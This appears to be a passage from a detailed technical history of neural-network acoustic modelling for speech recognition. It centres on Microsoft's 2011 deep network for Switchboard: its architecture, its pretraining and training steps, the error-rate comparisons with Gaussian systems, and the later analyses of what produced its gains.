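In *Context-Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation in a Hybrid HMM-Neural Net Speech Recognition System*, Franco, Cohen and colleagues (1994) used one network to estimate the context from the sound and another to estimate the phone given both the sound and the context. They grouped contexts into eight broad classes of left-hand neighbour and eight of right-hand neighbour. All the contexts shared one hidden layer, but each had its own set of output weights, bringing the total to about 1.4 million weights. Each set started from the weights of the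 context-independent network, and training stopped when accuracy on separate data no longer improved, so that contexts with few examples did not drift too far from those starting weights.

The new network made 28% fewer word errors on average than the same group's context-independent hybrid. But sixteen broad classes describe context more coarsely than the thousands of tied states a decision tree can find, and the network's share of the computing during recognition rose more than fourfold.

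Predicting those tied states directly would have been simpler, but according to Seide and colleagues, researchers had long assumed that a network could not model thousands of them accurately. That assumption was more reasonable in 1994 than it looks now. Resource Management provided about 1.5 million training frames. Divided among the 2011 model's 9,304 states, they would average about 160 frames per state, compared with roughly 12,000 for the 309 hours of Switchboard.

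Computing power was the other obstacle. Training the 300,000 weights took Renals and colleagues one to two days on a purpose-built machine with 16 signal processors, which was about a hundred times faster than their workstations. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a review by four research groups, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) conclude that the hardware and training methods of the time were inadequate for training networks with many hidden layers on a lot of data, and that networks with a single hidden layer were not enough better than Gaussian mixtures to challenge them. Gaussian training is also easy to divide among many computers, because each can process its own share of the recordings before the results are added up. Network training is much harder to divide because it updates the weights after every small batch.

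Tony Robinson at Cambridge built recognisers around recurrent networks. These networks feed their hidden units' values back in at the next frame, so there is no fixed limit on how far back they can draw information. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, write that recurrent networks fell out of favour because they were hard to train.

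### Networks as feature extractors

Neural networks remained in use in speech recognition mainly as a source of extra features for Gaussian systems. In the *tandem* method, developers train a network to classify phones. They usually take the logarithms of its outputs and remove the correlations between them to suit the Gaussians. They then append the results to the ordinary features and train a Gaussian system on the combined set. *Bottleneck* features come from a hidden layer that is much narrower than the others. All the information the network uses to classify has to pass through this layer's few dozen values, which become the features.

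Both methods let a laboratory keep its existing recogniser, including its discriminative training and speaker adaptation. In 2004 SRI and its partners used such features in a Gaussian system for telephone speech, trained on about 2,000 hours of calls. Some of the strongest "Gaussian" systems before 2011 therefore already contained a neural network, although the baseline in Microsoft's 2011 comparison did not.

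### Deep networks for phones, then for voice search

The return to neural networks began with a small task, recognizing phones in TIMIT. TIMIT is a collection of short sentences read aloud, with every phone marked, and researchers use it to test the recognition of phones rather than words. At a 2009 workshop, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton of the University of Toronto presented networks with up to eight hidden layers and a few thousand units in each. They set the initial weights by pretraining, a method explained below.

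The results were good but not dramatic. In Hinton and colleagues' table, a six-layer pretrained network has a phone error rate of 22.4%, against 24.8% for Microsoft researchers' elaborate model of speech movements. A Gaussian system with triphones and discriminative training did better, at 21.7%, but an eight-layer network with a simpler input, the energy in each frequency band, reached 20.7%. Microsoft's researchers found that their own model and the deep network made very different errors, which Deng and colleagues give as a reason for pursuing networks further.

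The TIMIT networks still predicted phones without context. In 2010, a collaboration between Toronto and Microsoft Research, where the Toronto student George Dahl was an intern, took the next step of predicting tied triphone states. In *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) used recordings of people asking their phones for businesses and places, with background noise, music and hesitations. They used 24 hours of training data and 761 tied states. They measured accuracy by whole sentences rather than words because the average query was about two words long.

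The best network had five hidden layers of 2,048 units. It got 69.6% of the test sentences right, against 63.8% for the best Gaussian system trained on the same data, a 16% relative reduction in sentence errors. A Gaussian system trained on the full 2,100 hours scored 62.9%, though it was trained only with maximum likelihood and about a tenth of the automatically confirmed transcripts were wrong.

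The experiments on the development set help to show which change mattered. All the networks in this table learned from the same labels.

| Acoustic model | Hidden layers | Sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, discriminative training | | 65.5% |
| Network, states of phones without context | 1 | 59.3% |
| Network, states of phones without context | 3 | 64.2% |
| Network, tied triphone states | 1 | 68.1% |
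| Network, tied triphone states | 3 | 69.6% |
| Network, tied triphone states | 5 | 70.3% |

Changing the outputs to tied states added 8.8 points with one hidden layer and 5.4 with three. With tied states, going from one layer to five added 2.2. A single hidden layer without any pretraining scored 68.0%, better than the best Gaussian system. So on this task, the assumption that networks could not handle tied states had probably held the field back more than the lack of depth had. Researchers may still not have been able to build the same thing in 1994, since even this shallow network had about 2.4 million weights, eight times as many as the one used for Resource Management. Depth also helped in a way that size alone did not, since a single layer of 16,000 units had slightly more weights than the five-layer network but reached only 68.6%.

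Training took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that can multiply large matrices very quickly. Dahl and colleagues found that training with the GPU was about 30 times faster than with the ordinary processor alone, so the same run would have taken roughly four months without it.

More transcribed speech also improved accuracy. *Roles of Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning in Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (Yu, Deng and Dahl, 2010) examined what each phase of training contributed. In Hinton and colleagues' summary of the work, doubling the recordings used for pretraining raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while doubling the transcribed recordings raised it to 71.7%. This was encouraging for anyone considering Switchboard, which had about 13 times as much transcribed speech as the original voice search set.

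### The 2011 network

Seide, Li and Yu applied the voice search method to Switchboard with very few changes. Hinton and colleagues say the training recipe was used "unaltered". The hybrid formula, the deep pretrained network and the tied-state outputs all existed by then. The scale was new: 309 hours of speech instead of 24, 9,304 tied states instead of 761, and up to nine hidden layers. Seide and colleagues believed nobody had used such a large output layer for this purpose before.

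The version they describe in most detail has seven hidden layers. Its input begins with the same 39 HLDA features per frame as the Gaussian baseline. The network takes the current frame plus five on each side, so it has 11 × 39 = 429 inputs covering a little over a tenth of a second. Each hidden layer has 2,048 units. If $v$ is the list of values coming into a layer, $W$ its matrix of weights and $a$ a list of constants called biases, the layer computes

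$$z = W^{T} v + a, \qquad \sigma(z_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_j}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve, which squeezes every total into the range from 0 to 1. The results become the input to the next layer. The output layer has one unit for each of the 9,304 tied states and turns its totals into probabilities that add up to one, an operation called softmax:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z_{s'}}}$$

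Here $o$ is the 11-frame input and $s$ is a tied state. Every unit connects to every unit in the layers next to it, so the layer sizes determine the number of weights.

| Connection | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 429 × 2,048 | 878,592 |
| Between the seven hidden layers | 6 × 2,048² | 25,165,824 |
| Last hidden layer to outputs | 2,048 × 9,304 | 19,054,592 |
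| Total | | 45,099,008 |

The biases add only about 24,000 parameters. Over 40% of the weights are in the final layer because there are so many states.

The network's 45.1 million parameters are about 150 times as many as the 1994 network had, but only about one and a half times as many as in the Gaussian model it replaced. That model had 40 Gaussians for each of the same 9,304 states. Each Gaussian needs 39 numbers for its centre, 39 for its spread and one for its weight in the mixture, which makes 29.4 million in all. A Gaussian's parameters matter only for the small fraction of frames that fall near it, while almost every frame influences the weights in a network's hidden layers. Hinton and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons networks use their parameters more efficiently.

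During recognition, the system divides each of the 9,304 outputs by its state's prior probability and passes the results to the Markov model, as in the hybrids of 1989.

### Training it

Training starts with a complete GMM-HMM, which supplies the tied states, the structure of the Markov model and the HLDA matrix. It also supplies the first labels for training the network that replaces the Gaussians. Human transcripts contain only the words, so the GMM-HMM finds the most probable path through the states for those words. This step, called forced alignment, assigns one of the 9,304 states to each of the about 111 million frames in the 309 hours of speech.

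The second step is **pretraining**, which sets the initial weights. Backpropagation from random weights was unreliable in deep networks because the corrections could grow or shrink greatly as they passed back through the layers. A network with so many weights could also fit accidental patterns in the training data. To address these problems, Hinton and others had introduced a method in 2006 that trained one layer at a time to model its own input, without using the labels.

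For this purpose, each pair of neighbouring layers becomes a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a probabilistic model with connections between the two layers but none within a layer. Training it involves four operations, repeated over the data:

1. Put a real input $v$ into the lower layer and compute each upper unit's probability of being on. Then switch each upper unit on or off at random with that probability.
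2. Run the same weights in the opposite direction to reconstruct the input from those on and off values.
3. Compute the upper units again from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight according to the difference between the two rounds.

For the weight between lower unit $i$ and upper unit $j$, the change is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \epsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\right)$$

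The angle brackets stand for averages over a batch of frames, $h_j$ is the value of the upper unit and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. The weight grows if the two units are active together more often for real speech than for the reconstruction, and shrinks if they are active together less often. When the layer reconstructs speech well, the two averages are nearly equal and the weights change little.

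The developers then fix that layer, run all the speech through it, and use its outputs as the data for the next pair. Microsoft trained the first layer with two passes through the 309 hours and each later layer with one. An upper unit's probability has the same formula as a unit's output in an ordinary network, so the weights carry over directly. Adding an output layer completes the network.

This procedure, called deep belief network pretraining, received much of the early credit for the success of deep networks. By 2013 Deng and colleagues had a more modest explanation: with plenty of labelled data, its main effect is to give the initial weights about the right scale, and there are simpler ways to do that. Microsoft had already tried one in 2011. It trained a network with one hidden layer on the labels, replaced the output layer with a second hidden layer and a new output layer, trained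 again, and continued until the network was deep enough. (How much either method helped on Switchboard is a question for the results.)

The third step is **backpropagation** through the whole network, using the state labels. Training maximises the total log probability of the correct states:

$$D = \sum_{t} \log P\big(s(t) \mid o(t)\big)$$

where $s(t)$ is the label of frame $t$. The error signal at each output is simply the target minus the output. If the network gives the correct state a probability of 0.2, the signal there is +0.8, and every other state gets a negative signal equal to its own probability. Microsoft updated the weights after every batch of about 1,000 frames, or ten seconds of speech, and cut the step size 40-fold after three sweeps. Training of this kind works best when the frames come in random order, but the data did not fit in the computer's memory, so the frames were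 shuffled within a moving window of 48 hours of speech.

Once the network was better than the Gaussians at telling states apart, Microsoft used it to redo the forced alignment, then trained further on the new labels. Bourlard and Morgan had relied on the same kind of realignment in 1989. In the voice search experiments, replacing labels from the best Gaussian system with labels from the network had raised accuracy on the development set from 70.7% to 71.7%.

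The last step, **sparsification**, removed weights that had little effect. Microsoft began it after at least four sweeps, when the weights had become fairly stable; starting earlier did harm. It set all weights below a threshold to zero and continued training, zeroing any weight that then fell below half the threshold. The lower cutoff kept small weights from reappearing without abruptly deleting ones that had only just shrunk. This removed about two thirds of the weights, leaving 15.2 million, roughly half the number of parameters in the Gaussian model.

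Training the seven-layer model took about 20 passes through the data and 30 days of processing on one or two Nvidia Tesla GPUs, each with 448 cores, in a single computer. The weights stayed in GPU memory to avoid slow transfers, and only the batches of features and labels were copied in. A second GPU made training only 25% faster because the two had to exchange the values of every layer. Spreading such small batches over several servers was impractical.

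The 2011 network had about 150 times as many weights as the Resource Management network and was trained on 74 times as many frames, with four times as many sweeps. By a rough calculation, training it in 1994 at the speed of the 16-processor machine would have taken more than a century. Even in 2011, training without a GPU would have taken about two and a half years, if the 30-fold advantage that Dahl and colleagues measured also applied here. Training with a GPU took about a month, which was feasible but left little room for trying alternatives. Deng and colleagues recall that training was so slow at first that nobody could establish which parts of the recipe were responsible for its success.

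## August to December 2011: the Switchboard results and what produced them

Seide, Li and Yu changed only the component that scored each frame, replacing Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network, which makes the 2011 comparison unusually easy to interpret. Both systems were trained on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls and used the same 39 HLDA features per frame, 9,304 tied triphone states, 58,000-word dictionary and language model. Both decoded the audio in a single pass, without adapting to the speaker.

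The 309-hour figure covers only the recordings. The language model was built from transcripts of the 2,000-hour Fisher collection and written text, so it probably suited the Fisher calls in RT03S-FSH well. Both systems used it, so it gave the network no advantage. If anything, the Gaussians had the advantage in training, because Microsoft had refined them with a variant of MMI, which compares whole transcripts, while the network was trained only to label one frame at a time.

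In a short summary of the work from 2012, Seide and colleagues list the word error rates on five test sets.

| Test set | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT03S-FSH | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Hub5'00-SWB | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Mobile phone half of the 2003 test | 37.6% | 27.5% | 27% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | 26% |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | 28% |

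In their original paper, Seide and colleagues reported gains of 22% to 28% on four test sets that resemble the training calls less closely. These are the last three in the table and a second set of voicemails, which must account for the 22%. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of recording, but most of it remained.

Hub5'00-SWB was Microsoft's development set, and the team learned only later that most of its speakers also appear in the training data. This overlap might have lowered a large network's error rate on that set. The relative reduction was just as large, however, on RT03S-FSH, which shares no speakers with the training data.

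Another laboratory soon found gains of similar size. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Investigation of Deep Neural Networks (DNN) for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, describe networks that the Chinese speech company iFlytek trained on 320 hours of English telephone calls. The networks made 28% fewer errors than iFlytek's own MPE-trained Gaussian system on both the 1998 and the 2001 NIST calls. On three Mandarin tasks, with 70 to 700 hours of training speech, the reduction ranged from 20% to 29%.

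### From one wide layer to seven

Microsoft also measured several intermediate versions of the network. Each row in the table below differs from the row above it by one change. The last column gives each change's share of the total gain on Hub5'00-SWB.

| Acoustic model | Hub5'00-SWB | RT03S-FSH | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% | 27.4% | |
| Network, one layer of 4,634 units, single frames | 26.0% | 29.4% | −25% |
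| + five neighbouring frames on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% | 39% |
| Seven layers of 2,048 units instead of one | 17.1% | 19.6% | 71% |
| + labels realigned with the network | 16.4% | 18.6% | 11% |
| + sparsification | 16.1% | 18.5% | 5% |

The shares use logarithms because successive relative reductions do not add up, while the logarithms of the ratios between successive error rates do. For the step from one layer to seven, the share is

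$$\frac{\ln(22.4/17.1)}{\ln(23.6/16.1)} = \frac{0.270}{0.382} \approx 0.71$$

On RT03S-FSH the same calculation gives 69%.

The single-layer network without neighbouring frames did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, even though its features for change over time already gave it some information about the surrounding sound. Adding the neighbouring frames cut its errors by 14%. According to Seide and colleagues, that is nearly twice what Gaussian systems gain from neighbouring frames with methods such as fMPE.

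At that point the network had as many weights as the final model and lacked only its depth and the two finishing steps. It made only 5% fewer errors than the Gaussian system on Hub5'00-SWB and 6% fewer on RT03S-FSH. If Microsoft had stopped there, the result would have been like those of the 1990s, when networks were competitive with Gaussian mixtures but not clearly worth the trouble. Spreading the same number of weights over seven layers then removed 24% of the remaining errors on both sets.

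Realignment reduced the word error rate by a further 4–5%. Sparsification reduced it by only 0.3 points on one set and 0.1 on the other, so some of that gain may be chance.

The figure for the single wide layer is slightly uncertain. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) reprinted Microsoft's results with 22.6% instead of 22.4%, which would raise the share for depth to 73%. A more serious problem is that the shares depend on the order of the steps, because Microsoft added depth only after adding the neighbouring frames.

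### How much depth, and how much pretraining

Microsoft also varied the number of layers one by one. These are the error rates on Hub5'00-SWB, with deep belief network pretraining and before realignment:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 24.2% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 2,048 | 18.4% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 17.8% |
| 5 | 2,048 | 17.2% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 17.1% |
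| 9 | 2,048 | 17.0% |
| 1 | 3,772 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 16,000 | 22.1% |

Going from one layer to nine lowered the error rate by 7.2 points, of which the second layer accounted for 3.8 and the third for 2.0. Layers beyond the fifth added almost nothing. Microsoft went as far as 11 layers and 66 million weights, which it believed was the largest network anyone had used for speech recognition, but the error rate stayed at 17.0%.

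Each extra layer also adds weights, so the upper part of the table does not separate the effect of depth from that of size, but the single-layer rows do. The single layer of 3,772 units has as many weights as the five-layer network but made 31% more errors. The single layer of 16,000 units has more than 150 million weights, over three times as many as the seven-layer network, but its error rate was still 22.1%. Two layers of 2,048 units had a lower error rate with about 24 million weights.

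Maas, Qi and colleagues at Stanford later found a similar limit to the gains from enlarging networks that were already deep. In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), they trained five-layer networks on the 300 hours of Switchboard, using speaker-adapted features. Going from 36 million weights to 200 million cut the word error rate on the training calls from 17.5% to 11.6%, but on Hub5'00-SWB only from 15.1% to 15.0%. A network of 100 million weights did slightly better on Hub5'00-SWB, at 14.5%.

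Pretraining mattered much less than depth. With two or three hidden layers, networks that started from random weights had word error rates nearly 2 points higher than those with deep belief network pretraining. With seven layers, the difference was only 0.3 points. A seven-layer network without pretraining therefore had a word error rate of about 17.4%, 26% lower than the Gaussian system's.

Dahl and colleagues, who developed the method, had expected the opposite, and predicted in the voice search paper that pretraining would become even more important as networks got deeper. Seide and colleagues attribute the result to approximations in the method. Each restricted Boltzmann machine models its input imperfectly, and the next one learns from its output, so the errors build up from layer to layer.

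In December, Microsoft also improved the simpler alternative to deep belief network pretraining, which was to grow the network one layer at a time. It now made only one pass through the data after adding each layer, with large steps to bring the weights near a good solution, whereas in August it had trained to convergence each time. With seven layers, this beat deep belief network pretraining by 0.3 points. Deep belief network pretraining had revived interest in deep networks, but it was neither necessary for the Switchboard result nor the best way to get it. Maas and colleagues note that researchers later obtained nearly identical results from random initial weights.

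### Features the deep network could do without

The December study was mainly about whether the techniques that had improved Gaussian systems would also improve networks. The table lists the techniques in the order they were added, with the relative reduction in errors from each on Hub5'00-SWB.

| Technique | Gaussian mixtures | Network, one layer | Network, seven layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLDA | 8% | none | none |
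| VTLN | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Linear transform for each speaker | 5% | 4% | 2% |

HLDA raised the word error rate of both networks by 0.1 points. Microsoft had expected it not to help, because HLDA multiplies the features by a matrix, which a network's first layer already does. Backpropagation can find the projection that best separates the states, without requiring the results to be uncorrelated.

The size of the network's advantage depends on which Gaussian system it is compared with. With basic features and maximum likelihood training, the Gaussian system had a word error rate of 28.7%, against 17.0% for a seven-layer network on the same features, a reduction of 41%. Seide and colleagues did not present that figure as their main result, since HLDA and discriminative training were standard for Gaussian systems by then. Against the system that had both, the reduction was 28%, and realignment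 and sparsification raised it to 32%.

VTLN helped the one-layer network almost as much as it helped the Gaussian system, but it hardly helped the seven-layer network. This surprised Microsoft, because nothing in the network's design rescales the frequencies of each voice. The result suggests that the deeper network had learned by itself to disregard much of the frequency variation between voices. When Microsoft took the scaling factors from the Gaussian system, the deep network's gain from VTLN disappeared entirely.

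A deep network probably made about half of the benefit of VTLN redundant, rather than nearly all of it as the table suggests. Nearly all the test speakers in Hub5'00-SWB also appear in the training data, so the network had less need to generalise to new voices. On RT03S-FSH, which shares no speakers with the training data, VTLN lowered the final network's error rate from 18.5% to 17.6%, a relative reduction of 5% and a little more than half of what the Gaussians gained there. Pan and colleagues likewise found a gain of about 3% for a six-layer network, compared with about 7% for Gaussian mixtures, even though their scaling factors also came from a Gaussian system.

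Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why more layers should make a network less sensitive to such differences. Suppose the input to a layer changes by a small amount $\delta$, for example because a different person says the same sound. If $v'$ is the layer's output and $W$ its weights, the output changes by approximately

$$\delta' \approx \mathrm{diag}\big(v'(1-v')\big)\, W^{T} \delta$$

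The factor $v'(1-v')$ is the slope of the S-shaped curve. It is never more than 0.25 and is close to zero for a unit that is almost fully on or off, as many are. The weights are mostly small too. In a six-layer network trained on 30 hours of Switchboard, 98% of the weights above the input layer were below 0.5 in size. As a result, the average factor by which a layer could magnify a small change was less than one in every layer, so small differences tend to shrink as they pass up through the network. The largest factor was above one, which is necessary to keep similar sounds apart at the boundary between two states.

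The shrinking is measured, but the argument does not prove that it lowered the error rate. The argument also applies only to variation in the training data. Yu and colleagues trained one network on voice searches recorded with a wide range of frequencies. It got 27.5% of words wrong on similar recordings and 53.5% on the same recordings reduced to telephone bandwidth. When they converted part of the training data to telephone bandwidth, the rates were 28.3% and 29.3%.

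### Neighbouring frames, tied states or depth

The researchers involved disagreed about which part of the model contributed most to the gain, and some of them gave more than one answer. In the 2012 review by four research groups, Hinton and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and modelling tied states. They don't mention depth there, but they list it as a third cause in their section on Switchboard and reprint the table in which it has the largest effect. Dong Yu co-wrote both the review and the 2013 paper, which has a section titled "Deeper is better".

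Pan and colleagues went further than the review and attributed almost the entire gain to neighbouring frames. They had noticed that on single frames, even a deep network was no better than discriminatively trained Gaussians. On the 2001 calls, a five-layer network scored 33.1% and the Gaussian system 32.8%. But their experiments also varied both depth and the number of frames, which Microsoft's did not, and together they support a different conclusion. These are the word error rates on the 2001 calls:

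| Hidden layers (2,000 units each) | One frame | 11 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 34.8% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 23.7% |

Starting from the top left, adding the neighbouring frames first, as Microsoft did, reduces errors by 11%, and adding the extra layers then removes another 25%. Measured in logarithms, depth accounts for 70% of the total reduction, almost exactly its share in Microsoft's experiment. If the layers are added first, they remove only 6% of the errors and the neighbouring frames then remove 28%. Depth's share drops to 17%, although both orders start and end with the same networks.

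Depth and neighbouring frames therefore worked mainly in combination. If their separate effects on the simplest network had added up, errors would have fallen by 17%, but they fell by 33%. Measured in logarithms, more than half of the improvement required both. The proportions are nearly the same for the 1998 calls. This is probably because a single frame contains little for extra layers to model, while 11 overlapping frames contain patterns too complicated for one layer to model fully. Unlike Microsoft, Pan and colleagues did not hold the number of weights constant, so part of their gain from depth could come from the additional weights, but Microsoft's result for 16,000 units suggests that this part is small.

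A short window gave most of the improvement. On iFlytek's 70-hour Mandarin task, adding one frame on each side lowered the six-layer network's character error rate from 17.0% to 14.2%. Extending the window to 11 frames lowered it to 13.4%, and 13 frames were slightly worse.

Tied states are harder to assess because Microsoft never tested a network without them on Switchboard. Every network in its 2011 tables predicts the same 9,304 states. The Gaussian baseline uses those states too, so they cannot by themselves explain why the network beat it. But they may explain why this network beat Gaussian mixtures when the networks of the 1990s, which mostly predicted phones without context, had not.

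The voice search experiment did compare networks with and without tied states, and its results favour the review's summary. Going from one layer and phone states to three layers and tied states cut sentence errors on the development set by 25%. Measured in logarithms, tied states account for 56% to 83% of that gain, again depending on which change comes first. Depth helped much less than on Switchboard. With tied states, going from one layer to five removed 7% of sentence errors, compared with 29% of word errors on Switchboard. The two error measures are not directly comparable, but the difference is large. The extra layers may have helped more on Switchboard because its training set was 13 times larger. The review's summary understates the effect of depth on Switchboard.

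Raissi, Beck and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University later ran a version of the missing Switchboard test in *Context-Dependent Acoustic Modeling without Explicit Phone Clustering* (2020). They trained recurrent networks that read the audio in both directions on the usual 300 hours. The word error rate on Hub5'00 was 17.3% with 136 outputs for phone states without context, and 13.9% with 9,001 tied triphone states, a reduction of 20%. These networks were much more powerful than those of 2011, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the same ratio had applied to Microsoft's seven-layer network, its error rate would have been about 21% without tied states instead of 17.1%. That would still have been about a tenth lower than the Gaussian system's error rate, rather than more than a quarter lower.

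The Aachen experiments also separate the effect of context from the effect of tying. Raissi and colleagues built a network with no tied states that estimates the left neighbour, the current phone state and the right neighbour in turn, each given the ones before. Bourlard, Morgan and two colleagues had described a factoring of this kind in 1992. The 2020 network's word error rate was 13.6%, slightly lower than that of the network with tied states. In a follow-up, *Improving Factored Hybrid HMM Acoustic Modeling without State Tying* (2022), Raissi, Beck and colleagues trained such a model from scratch, without tied states at any stage, and again beat the standard design. So the network needed information about the neighbouring sounds, but a decision tree was not the only way to supply it. Decoding was much faster with tied states, however. With the simpler of two language models, the 2020 network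 without tied states took about 12 times the length of the recording to decode it, and the one with tied states took half the length.

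## How the 2011 result compared with the strongest existing systems

The one-third reduction comes from comparing two matched single-pass systems, neither of which was the best recogniser of its day. The strongest Gaussian systems had used several adapted passes for more than a decade, and since 2004 they had been trained on about 2,000 hours of calls, compared with 309 for the matched pair. The network's lead over those systems was much smaller, and it probably had no lead on one of the two test sets.

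### Microsoft's own Gaussian systems

In December 2011 Seide and colleagues published scores for stronger Gaussian systems of their own, and for the network after adaptation to each speaker.

| Gaussian system | Network (309 hours) | Hub5'00-SWB | RT03S-FSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 309 hours, single pass | Single pass | 23.6% to 16.1% (down 32%) | 27.4% to 18.5% (down 33%) |
| 309 hours, adapted | Adapted | 20.4% to 15.5% (down 24%) | |
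| 2,000 hours, multi-pass adapted | Single pass | 17.1% to 16.1% (down 6%) | 18.6% to 18.5% (down 0.5%) |
| 2,000 hours, multi-pass adapted | Adapted | 17.1% to 15.5% (down 9%) | 18.6% to 16.9% (down 9%) |

Adaptation narrows the gap because it helped the Gaussians more. On Hub5'00-SWB, VTLN and fMLLR removed 14% of the Gaussian system's errors. VTLN and a similar transform removed only 4% of the network's. (The network's version finds each speaker's matrix by backpropagation, choosing the values that make the states in its own first transcript more probable.)

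The 24% reduction slightly overstates the network's advantage, because its 15.5% error rate includes gains from realignment and sparsification. Without those two steps, the adapted network scored 16.4%, a reduction of 20%. The paper's conclusion also gives the network an advantage of more than 30% over a Gaussian system with VTLN, but the paper's error rates on Hub5'00-SWB, 21.5% and 16.1%, amount to a 25% reduction. Microsoft gave no score for an adapted 309-hour Gaussian system on RT03S-FSH. If adaptation helped as much there as on Hub5'00-SWB, that system would have scored about 23.7%, and the adapted network would have made 29% fewer errors.

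Microsoft's best Gaussian system was trained on the 2,000-hour Fisher collection, used 72 Gaussians per state instead of 40, adapted to each speaker with VTLN and MLLR, and combined several outputs with ROVER. It made 28% fewer errors than the single-pass Gaussian system on Hub5'00-SWB and 32% fewer on RT03S-FSH. Replacing the Gaussians with a deep neural network reduced errors by about as much as all of these additions combined. The network was trained on less than a sixth as much speech as the best Gaussian system and had 15.2 million non-zero weights, compared with that system's 102.4 million parameters.

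Nobody knew how well the network would do if it were also trained on 2,000 hours of speech. Training on 309 hours had taken about 30 days, so training on 2,000 hours at the same speed would have taken more than six months. Seide and colleagues said inefficient training was the main obstacle to wider use.

The network's lead over the 2,000-hour Gaussian system was 6% on Hub5'00-SWB and almost nothing on RT03S-FSH, probably because of the training data. Hub5'00-SWB consists of Switchboard calls, like the network's training data, and 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in that data. The Gaussian system was trained on Fisher calls, which make up RT03S-FSH.

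The speaker overlap between the training and test data can't explain the main result, since the error reduction was just as large on RT03S-FSH, where no speakers overlap. The overlap matters more in the comparison with the 2,000-hour system, which was trained mostly on other speakers.

### The best Gaussian results from any laboratory

Other laboratories had done better than Microsoft's 2,000-hour system. On Hub5'00-SWB, the best published result from a Gaussian system before 2011 seems to have been the 16.4% that Woodland and colleagues reported for Cambridge in 2002. The network set a record on this test, but by less than one percentage point. Its error rate was 16.1%, or 15.5% after adaptation, which were relative reductions of 2% and 5%.

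The record was also nine years old and predated the large gains of 2003 and 2004. The laboratories that made those gains reported them on newer calls. IBM's 2004 system made 21% fewer errors on the 2003 test than the best 2003 entry. The same relative reduction from Cambridge's 16.4% would give about 13% on Hub5'00-SWB. This is a rough guess because it leaves out any progress between 2002 and 2003, and because most of IBM's added training speech came from Fisher rather than Switchboard.

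IBM published only a combined score for the Fisher and mobile phone halves of the 2003 test, so its error rate on the Fisher half (RT03S-FSH) has to be estimated. *Cambridge STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) reports that a fast Cambridge system had an error rate of 24.6% on the whole test and 28.7% on the mobile phone calls. The halves are about the same size, so its error rate on the Fisher calls must have been about 20.5%, or five sixths of the combined rate. Microsoft's single-pass Gaussian scores split in almost the same proportion. Applying that ratio to IBM's combined rate of 16.1% gives an estimate of 13.4% on the Fisher calls.

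A second comparison gives nearly the same number. The best system of 2004 had a word error rate of 13.5% on the EARS programme's fixed set of Fisher calls, which gave results very similar to those on RT03S-FSH. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports that the system took 18.3 times the length of the recording to run.

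The best Gaussian systems of 2004 would probably have had an error rate of 13% or 14% on the main test set of the 2011 paper. The network's error rate of 18.5% was more than a third higher, and its 16.9% with adaptation was about a quarter higher.

Microsoft compared its network with a word error rate of 17–18% on similar calls, taken from a 2006 journal issue on the EARS work. This comparison makes the network look closer to the best existing systems than it was. *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that scored 18.3% on the 2004 test, but IBM reported 15.2% on the same test in the same issue.

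The SRI system was among those already using extra features from neural networks. It ran two chains of decoding steps, adapted each chain to the other's output, and merged the results. One chain used the extra features, which came from four networks, each with about 8 million weights and a hidden layer of 10,000 to 20,000 units. The four networks had about 32 million weights in total, compared with 45 million in the 2011 network, and were trained on six times as much speech. Stolcke and colleagues first estimated that training would take 18 months. They shortened it by using only part of the data and larger weight updates in the early passes.

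Adding these features lowered the word error rate on the 2004 test from 20.3% to 18.3%, a 10% relative reduction. That is far less than the 2011 reduction, but the baseline was a multi-pass adapted system. The networks also had fewer layers than the later model and classified only 46 phone categories instead of tied triphone states.

### Matched systems or records

The best error rate anyone had achieved, which is what people usually mean by the state of the art, did not change on RT03S-FSH in 2011 and fell by at most 0.9 points on Hub5'00-SWB. These results do not support the idea that telephone transcription suddenly improved in August 2011.

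But a record score alone isn't enough to tell which ingredient produced it. IBM's 2004 score came from 2,100 hours of speech, three acoustic models adapted to one another's output, features trained with fMPE, and a language model with 100 million word sequences. Microsoft's network had none of these. Testing whether a network scores frames better than Gaussian mixtures do requires replacing one with the other and keeping the rest of the system the same, as Microsoft did. This matched comparison is also a better guide to possible later gains, because developers could add many of the missing ingredients to the network. Speaker adaptation alone cut its word error rate from 18.5% to 16.9%.

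The evidence that the network got its result from a simpler, faster recogniser is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues also built a real-time version of IBM's 2004 system, which made only two decoding passes and ran in 92% of the recording's length. It scored 19.0% on the 2004 test, a quarter more errors than the full system. If the ratio was similar on RT03S-FSH, this real-time Gaussian system would have scored about 17%, roughly the same as the adapted network seven years later.

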